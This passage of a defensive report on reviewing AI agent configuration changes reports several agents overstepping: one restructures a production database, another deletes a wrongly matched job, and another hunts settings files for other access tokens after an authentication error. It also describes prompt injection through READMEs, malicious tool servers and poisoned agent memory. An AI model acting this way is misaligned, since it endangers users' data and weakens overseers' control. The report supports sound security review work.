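Someone who reads only the wording will probably find the first line helpful, since the assistant can now look up a delivery on the courier's website. The deletion looks like a business decision to spend less staff time on refunds. A good reader would notice that the deletion has nothing to do with parcels and ask why it was included. They might also find an older sentence, "be generous with customers who are upset", which mattered less while staff had to approve large refunds. These objections are useful but concern the shop's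 spending and treatment of customers more than its security.

Someone who reads the permissions will ask what the refund tool accepts. If the payment system itself refuses any refund over $50 without a staff member's code, deleting the sentence makes little difference. If it doesn't, the deleted sentence was the only limit, and a weak one, since the assistant could have ignored it. This reader will also see that the assistant can now read web pages written by strangers, and that each page request sends some information to whoever runs the site. Since the assistant can also see customers' orders, it could now send those details out. The reader could propose letting it open only the courier's tracking page, which would keep most of the benefit.

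Neither reader can tell how often the assistant will do something wrong. It might still ask about large refunds because of an instruction elsewhere in the prompt to be careful with money. It might not have followed the $50 rule for months. It might refuse a rude demand for $400 but pay when a polite e-mail mentions a manager's approval. To find out, somebody has to run the assistant with the new configuration and send it e-mails like these.

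A few test attempts aren't enough to judge whether an assistant is secure. If it wrongly pays one false claim in 100, a reviewer who tries 20 false claims has an 82% chance of seeing no mistake. Dishonest customers can keep trying, and if they submit 100 false claims, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be paid. The result also depends on the tester's methods. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a fixed set of attacks on an e-mail assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while attacks that an automated process kept adapting succeeded 96.7% of the time.

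### Looking for dangerous combinations

Reviewers can still assess much of an agent's security without predicting its behaviour. They can assume that an attacker will sometimes control the agent and ask what the attacker could then do. Two rules from 2025 take this approach. Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent, because an attacker could use the content to make the agent send the data out. Under Meta's broader "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval.

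Here is the shop's assistant before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Customers' orders | Customers' orders |
| Untrusted content | E-mails | E-mails and web pages |
| Outward communication | None, since staff send the replies | Requests to websites |
| Power to change things | Refunds, with approval above $50 | Refunds of any size |

The first line of the change completes Willison's combination. Under Meta's rule, the assistant already had all three properties, because it could pay out money after reading a stranger's e-mail. Only refunds above $50 were supervised, and the second line removes that supervision. A reviewer who knew both rules would have good reason to object to each line without having to predict how the model will respond.

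David C describes a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Customers can't issue themselves refunds, so an assistant that has just read a customer's e-mail shouldn't be able to issue one either, and could only recommend it to staff. This is much safer, but the shop loses most of the time savings it wanted.

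The looser rules can miss some dangers. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files may do serious harm even if it never sees private data. The rules can also flag too many agents. A coding agent that reads web pages, works on a company's private code and can run commands has all three of Meta's properties, and many programmers use one every day. If the organisation requires human approval for every flag, people will again get permission prompts that they approve almost automatically.

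These rules also require an accurate list of what the agent can do. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent, with written descriptions for the model to read. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 of these tools and found that only 7% of the descriptions included any security restriction or warning about misuse. A reviewer who wants to know a tool's limits will usually have to read its code.

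The list of tools can also change after approval. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that connect to MCP servers switch on new tools automatically when a server adds them. If the operator of a remote server adds a tool for deleting code repositories, agents that use the server can then delete repositories without anyone having to approve the tool. The paper recommends blocking any tool that isn't on an approved list until somebody reviews it.

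### What the reviewer is told

The title "Help customers track parcels" would not have alerted anybody to the missing refund limit. Real descriptions of prompt changes are often less informative. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined the messages for 931 commits that changed a prompt. Only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about one in fifteen of all the commits, gave some detail about what had changed or why.

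Developers may have explained some of these changes elsewhere, and the data end in August 2024, when fewer teams had much experience with prompts. But most of the changes came in commits that added features, where a reviewer has plenty of other code to look at. Developers may not be able to explain a change later, because they struggle to remember what they have tried, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025).

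Instruction files for coding agents raise the same problem because developers keep editing them. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 59% to 67% of these files more than once, depending on the agent, and that only 14.8% contained security instructions. A reviewer therefore often has no stated security rule to check an edit against.

People also seem to spend less time on configuration. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that, among coding agents' security-related pull requests, people reviewed those about configuration and compliance markedly faster than the others. The paper interprets this as good judgement, with reviewers saving their effort for changes that could weaken security. That may be right for much ordinary configuration, and short changes take less time to read. But the support assistant's two lines would also have been quick to review, and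 they could have cost the shop far more than a long change to its code.

### Whether reviewers understand the risk

Experience with older security problems can mislead people about prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that even experienced web developers don't understand it well, and that many security professionals he talks to assume it works like SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect a complete fix. He is well placed to judge, but this is his impression and he hasn't measured it.

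Interviews with 28 independent agent developers in China suggest the same (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*). Only one brought up prompt injection without being asked, and that developer compared it to traditional attacks on databases. Eight recognised that somebody might attack their agent through its prompts. One had learned this when a viewer's comment made a digital presenter meow like a cat. Most worried more about harmful or false answers, which their users would notice and complain about.

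These developers worked alone or in small groups, and only one had a background in security or privacy, so a bank's security team would presumably do better. But people who volunteer for an interview about their agents may be more engaged than most. Zhang and colleagues also caution that they weren't trying to produce statistics.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested whether people could recognise malicious MCP servers. Its 20 participants included developers, researchers, students and six people with a security role. They used a mock website offering 13 servers, four of them malicious. They first chose servers for a travel-planning agent without any warning, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. The researchers then told them that four servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four.

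One person found all four and eight people found none. The 20 participants made 23 of a possible 80 correct identifications, an average of 1.15 each. Someone naming four servers at random would average 1.23. Participants who named fewer than four may have been more discerning than that comparison suggests, but the group clearly did poorly. The six with a security role found 13 of a possible 24 (54%), while the other 14 found 10 of 56 (18%). Specialists apparently help a lot, although one of the six found none.

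Fourteen participants relied mainly on reading the source code, checking for things like file access and communication with outside servers. That is sensible for ordinary malware, but some of the attacks were in the text that the model would read, and even participants with security or development experience showed little awareness of that danger. Automated scanners have a similar weakness. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested them on *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Two scanners that detected attacks in code well caught only about a third of one kind of attack made through the instructions.

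When the researchers revealed which servers were malicious, only one participant could explain the attack in which a server behaves well at first and turns malicious later. A reviewer who doesn't think of this attack has no reason to ask whether a tool can change after approval.

People can miss an attack written in prose even when they are reading it for mistakes. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people three README files each. A README explains what software does and how to install it, and coding agents often follow its instructions. Each file contained a planted instruction that would lead an agent to leak private data. The researchers asked participants to mark unclear or incomplete sentences and didn't mention security.

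Nobody identified the planted instruction in any of the 45 reviews. In 18 of them, participants noticed the instruction and criticised its wording but suspected nothing worse. In another three, they had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

The study had only 15 participants, mostly graduate students at one university. Even if 18% of such readers could spot the instruction, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. The result is also weak evidence about people who know they should look for an attack. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether similar files were safe, it flagged 90% of those with a planted instruction and none of the safe ones, though it flagged only 30% when the instruction was on a linked page. The files evidently contained enough for an alert reader to notice the attack.

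### When reviewers caught everything

In one small test, human reviewers caught every harmful instruction that reached them. *VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that operate office software and keep a *memory*, a file of lessons from earlier tasks that they consult in later ones. A bad lesson there acts like a bad line in a system prompt. The researchers tried to plant 60 harmful instructions, and 13 got past two automated filters. Human reviewers removed all 13 during a routine check.

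This was easier than reviewing the support assistant because the harmful entries were short, each made sense by itself, and some were blatant, such as "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions". The reviewers' job was to find bad entries, and software highlighted suspicious phrases for them. As with the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, a reader could tell that these entries were objectionable without knowing what tools the agent had or what else it might read.

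A perfect score on 13 items also doesn't rule out a fair number of misses, since reviewers who catch 80% of harmful entries would catch all 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the planted sentence survived almost letter for letter, so they wouldn't have counted a harmful lesson that the agent had reworded.

The reviewers don't seem to have achieved this by deleting everything. One agent's success rate on PowerPoint tasks rose from 47.2% to just over 50% with a memory that an expert had checked, which would be unlikely if the expert had removed much that was useful.

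The software also made review faster. In a separate internal study, experienced reviewers took about 8.4 seconds per entry with its help, compared with 72 seconds without it. At that rate a file of 50 entries is manageable, but Nguyen and colleagues expect a working assistant to produce thousands of potential entries a day, and 3,000 would take seven hours. Competent reviewers would then run short of time, as they do with code.

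### How far results on code and commands apply

In the code-review experiments, people found more security problems when they were asked to look for them, and this is probably the result that transfers best to prompts and configurations. The README readers had no such instruction and found nothing, while the memory reviewers were looking for bad entries and found them all. This difference fits the code-review result, although the two tasks also differed in many other ways. An organisation loses little by telling its prompt reviewers to ask how an attacker could use the change.

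The hit rates from the code experiments don't carry over to prompts and agent configurations. In those experiments, a reviewer with enough knowledge could have found every flaw by reading the code. Part of the danger in a prompt change depends on how the model responds, which even an expert can't learn by reading the prompt. But when a change adds a tool or removes a limit, a reviewer with a list of the agent's permissions may do better than code reviewers, because there are only a few questions to ask and the answers are factual.

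The results on permission prompts are a poor guide to how much attention reviewers pay to system prompt changes. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were answering a long series of requests, whereas a company may change its system prompt only a few times a month, so fatigue should matter much less. Dangerous changes will still be rare, however, and reviewers who have never seen one may not expect one.

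An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would collect real changes to prompts and permissions, add a few that make an attack easier, and confirm the effect by running the system before and after each change. One group of reviewers would see only the changed text, a second would also see a list of everything the agent can read and do, and a third would see both of these and the results of test runs. If the researchers counted the harmful changes each group caught and the sound changes it rejected, a company could see whether to spend money on better reviewers, better lists or more tests.

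## What can replace approval of every item, and what does each substitute miss?

An organisation can replace most approvals with risk sorting, technical limits, automated checks and sampling. Each misses different problems, so the organisation needs to combine several of them. Some save reviewers' time, and others catch problems that reviewers overlook.

### Sorting changes by risk

Under risk sorting, someone assigns each change a risk level, and people review only the higher levels. This can save time and catch more flaws than reviewing everything. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and that reviewers who skim all 1,000 catch three. If they instead read only the 200 riskiest changes and catch 60% of the flaws there, they do better only if those 200 contain more than five of the flaws. They would catch 4.8 on average if the 200 contained eight flaws, but only 2.4 if they contained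 four. A random 200 would contain two on average, so the sorting has to be much better than chance.

The author of a change knows it best but usually wants it released quickly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a "Review Responsible", a person who decides whether an AI review is enough based on how critical or complex the change is. If that person has to read every change to sort it, changes will queue for them instead. Software can sort changes without taking anyone's time, but only by things it can measure, such as size or which files changed.

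Claude Code's auto mode sorts an agent's actions by rules of this kind. Actions that can't modify anything, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check, because the user can review them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Users can exempt more actions by writing their own rules, and many have exempted every Python program. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because the most damaging commands would otherwise never reach the classifier, but Anthropic admits that any list of them will be incomplete.

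If a flawed change is rated too low, nobody reviews it, however good the reviewers are, while rating a sound change too high wastes perhaps 20 minutes of a reviewer's time and makes the author wait. Size is a particularly bad guide to the risk of a configuration change. The two lines that gave the shop's support assistant web access and removed its refund limit would have counted as a tiny change. It would be safer to have a person review any edit that adds a tool or removes a limit, even a short one.

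### Limiting what an agent can do

Permission limits make a dangerous action fail even if somebody approves it. Isolation, or *sandboxing*, goes further and confines the agent to an environment so that it can't affect anything outside. Neither depends on a reviewer noticing anything, although a competent person has to set the limits and review any change to them.

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one, an agent tried to restructure a production database. An account without write access couldn't have done that. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Permission limits are less help there, because an agent that cancels jobs needs permission to cancel them. Restricting the agent to the user's own jobs would protect colleagues, but the agent could still cancel the wrong job of the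 user's.

Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A developer with a deadline may grant broad access and never withdraw it. Limits can also fail if credentials are left within an agent's reach. In one logged case, an agent got an authentication error and started searching settings files for other access tokens. A more powerful token would have let it bypass the limits on its own account.

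### Testing a configuration before release

An organisation can run the old and new configurations on the same test cases and compare the results. For the support assistant, the test cases could be e-mails that make false claims, and a program could count how many refunds each version pays.

Small differences take many runs to detect. If the old version pays 2% of false claims and the new one 4%, the shop needs about 1,140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. No reviewer could read that many replies before every change, but a program could check them overnight. The e-mails have to vary, since repeating one e-mail 1,140 times would show only how the assistant treats that e-mail.

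Tests also miss whatever nobody thought to test, as OpenAI found when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Having AI write the tests saves time, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests can run and pass yet detect faults less well than human-written ones.

No one seems to have published how many harmful configuration changes such tests catch. An organisation would have to plant some to find out. It should also repeat the tests after release, because a provider can update the model while the prompt stays the same.

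### What AI reviewers find

The best AI reviewers now find most of the bugs that people eventually find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers without mentioning a bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026. Each review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

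The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people noticed only afterwards. Yang and colleagues calculate that humans and the AI together would catch 82.1%, compared with 50% for humans alone. The 50% comes from taking half of the bugs from reviewers' comments and half from later repairs, so it isn't a measured hit rate. The 64.2% is better evidence that an AI reviewer adds to human review, because people had missed those bugs before merging.

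The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 more pull requests from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code. Some AI reviewers also relied on misleading descriptions of a change. Human reviewers have these weaknesses too, so an AI reviewer may need help on the same pull requests that people find hard.

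The benchmark covers bugs in general, not security flaws in particular, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Other studies suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three Claude models each reviewed five correct pull requests five times, with instructions to fix them. They changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and in five of those they deleted the feature. When the models also had a separate checking tool, which reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a small sample, and an instruction to fix something encourages edits, but these agents couldn't be trusted to recognise correct code without the tool.

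*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also describes systematic overcorrection, in which models judge that correct code fails its requirements. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that review agents designed to identify every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings. A company that demands a higher hit rate may therefore give its developers more false alarms.

Developers' replies are harder to interpret. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit in data up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them and rejected 56.3%. But the study included only comments that got a reply, which were fewer than one in ten of the tool's comments on specific lines of code. Developers may fix an obvious mistake without replying and write back mainly when they disagree, so the share of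 bad comments among all its comments could be much lower than 56.3%.

### What AI reviewers do to human reviewers

An AI review can also change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from ChatGPT's comments, some from a list of every planted problem that the researchers presented as AI-generated, and some were done unaided. Reviewers concentrated on the places the comments mentioned. With ChatGPT's comments, they found more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but they did not find more of the serious ones.

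ChatGPT has improved since then, but even the complete list, which didn't depend on ChatGPT's ability, saved no time. Reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Better AI reviewers may therefore catch more flaws without increasing human review capacity, unless people stop checking the AI's comments.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem in a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024. When reviewers commented on code, an AI suggested a fix. Showing reviewers these suggestions increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. Meta removed the delay by showing the suggestions to whoever wrote the code and collapsing them for reviewers.

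Projects that use AI reviewers sometimes decide on pull requests faster. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that moved quickly to AI agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

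Zhong and colleagues found no consistent gain in quality despite the faster reviews. Most kinds of AI-assisted review had more warning signs than human review, but the increase came mainly from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Any project that assigns one AI tool to every pull request will automatically show this sign. The researchers didn't count missed flaws, so their results can't show whether the faster reviews were worse.

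It does suggest that people were doing less of the inspection. When an AI agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually summarised the change, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees worried less about reviewing only at a high level when they trusted AI to fix many defects.

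### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

A reviewer built on the same model as the author may overlook the author's mistakes. If their shared training doesn't make a piece of code look wrong, the author may write it and the reviewer may accept it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when the reviewer sees only the code, because it then has no separate account of what the code should do. For example, a billing program that ignores refunds may pass review if the reviewer hasn't been told that refunds must be counted.

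A second AI reviewer, like a second human one, adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models come from the same developer or are individually accurate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a finding from that research that, on one set of tests, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Using a reviewer from another developer should therefore reduce shared errors, but it won't make the two models' errors independent.

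Song also tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer. Song couldn't verify some records of the same-model reviews.

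A new session might help a model review its own work more critically. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented them. Yet in Song's data, a new session made no significant difference to a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The argument about specifications predicts that withholding the requirements would hurt the reviewers, but the data did not clearly show this either. Both questions need a larger experiment with current models.

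### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

Classifiers save the most time where requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. Claude Code's auto mode uses two steps to keep interruptions rare. In the version Anthropic first described, a fast filter flags any suspicious action, then the same model reasons about it more carefully. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real overstepping ones. Adding the second step cuts the needless blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%.

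The classifier usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users may know better what they meant, so asking them makes sense when the request is ambiguous and the action is hard to undo. Auto mode goes back to prompting the user about each action after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

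In the tester experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but the commands had been planted for the study. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

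These rates cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so they don't measure how common harm is in ordinary use. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 10 with serious unrequested harm, and the system flagged all 10. If it also flagged 150 other manual sessions and 407 other auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. People who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work. The comparison is encouraging, but the experiment with testers is stronger evidence.

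After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate in a test by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. To follow that advice, users have to recognise such a change before the agent makes it, so they still need some way to sort changes by risk.

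A classifier can also add work for people later in the process. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the increase. If it did, a colleague who can review three pull requests an hour and used to receive 2.25 would now receive about 2.8. By the formula for a single reviewer, the average time a pull request spends in the queue and under review would rise from 1 hour 20 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

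### Reviewing a random sample

An organisation can release most items without review, inspect a random sample and reverse whatever turns out to be wrong. The size of the sample depends on how rare the flaws are. If a share *p* of items is flawed and the reviewer never misses a flaw, one random item looks sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* items in a sample look sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one flaw, that probability must be at most 5%:

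(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1% of items are flawed, *n* must be at least 298.1, so the organisation needs to review 299. A reviewer who finds only a share *h* of flaws will see one in a random item with probability *ph*, so *ph* replaces *p* in the formula:

| Share of items flawed | Reviewer finds every flaw | Finds 60% | Finds 40% | Finds 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
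| 5% | 59 | 99 | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 748 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 7,488 | 14,978 |

When reviewers check only a sample, their competence matters as much as their capacity. If they read 299 items and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all items are flawed, but only if they never miss a flaw. If they catch only 40% of flaws, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 2.5% are flawed. Both figures assume that flaws are independent and that the sample is a small part of the total.

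With sampling, the same 299 items are enough whether the organisation produces 30,000 a year or 3 million. At 20 minutes each, they take about 100 hours to read, so reviewers have time to be careful. Sampling also helps with risk sorting, because reviewers can check a random selection of changes rated low-risk to see how often dangerous ones were rated too low.

But sampling is much better at measuring how common flaws are than at removing them. If reviewers read 10% of items and find 40% of the flaws there, they catch only 4% of all flaws. So the organisation has to use these findings to fix the cause, perhaps by withdrawing a faulty prompt.

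Sampling cannot prevent an irreversible action, such as wiping a database that has no backup, because the action has already taken effect by the time somebody reviews it. Such actions need a technical block or a decision beforehand, even if they are rare.

Rollback has limits even when it is technically easy. The shop could restore the assistant's old prompt in a minute, but it might never recover the refunds already paid. And if other changes depend on the faulty one, reversing it could break them.

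### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes sampling people's understanding of AI-written work as well as the work itself. The audits are designed for companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, study it and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible for the work would explain, without help from AI, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They wouldn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect, and to have understood it when they did the work rather than learning it for the meeting.

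The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure would pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixed it. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. The results wouldn't affect performance reviews, to discourage people from hiding what they don't know.

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, nine random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have the same chance. Each audit needs an expert who knows the company's systems well, so a company could probably staff nine audits much more easily than 45.

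Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, although wordier code could also lower the rate.

Nobody has tried the audits in practice, and passing one wouldn't prove that the work is sound. The person who wrote the invoice page could explain its design perfectly and still not know about the missing check. The audits would be better at exposing people who approved work they don't understand. Reviewers now often meet authors who can't explain their own changes, so this is a real problem.

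### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation can compare these substitutes with human approval by testing them all on the same mix of realistic changes with planted flaws and changes that specialists have carefully checked. The hit rate is the share of flawed changes that a reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checked changes that it stops. A technical block should keep the planted flaws from reaching users even if everybody approves them.

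*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) similarly measures the share of known defects that AI reviewers find and the share of their comments that are useful. The share of useful comments also depends on how common flaws are, so the organisation still needs to count objections to sound changes.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted flaws has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

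The organisation should also record how many items each person reviews each day and how many are waiting, then compare hit rates on light and heavy days. It should randomise when each planted flaw appears, so that careless reviewers don't see most of theirs when they are busiest. If heavy workloads reduce the hit rate from 60% to 40%, the organisation needs nearly 100 planted flaws on each kind of day for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A small team would need to collect results for a long time or pool them with other teams.

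A lower hit rate on heavy days suggests that capacity is the problem and that sorting or sampling could help. If the hit rate is just as low on quiet days, the reviewers probably need training, better information or a specialist. The organisation can also check which flaws both the human reviewers and the AI reviewer missed, since using both won't catch those.

The organisation can supplement the planted bugs with real ones from its own history. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build their own benchmark this way, by tracing fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. This takes less invention and produces realistic flaws, but it leaves out any that nobody has found yet, which may include the hardest security flaws.

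Comparisons based only on ordinary review records are much less reliable. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in open-source projects were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. An organisation therefore has to decide who counts as a reviewer before it looks at the results.
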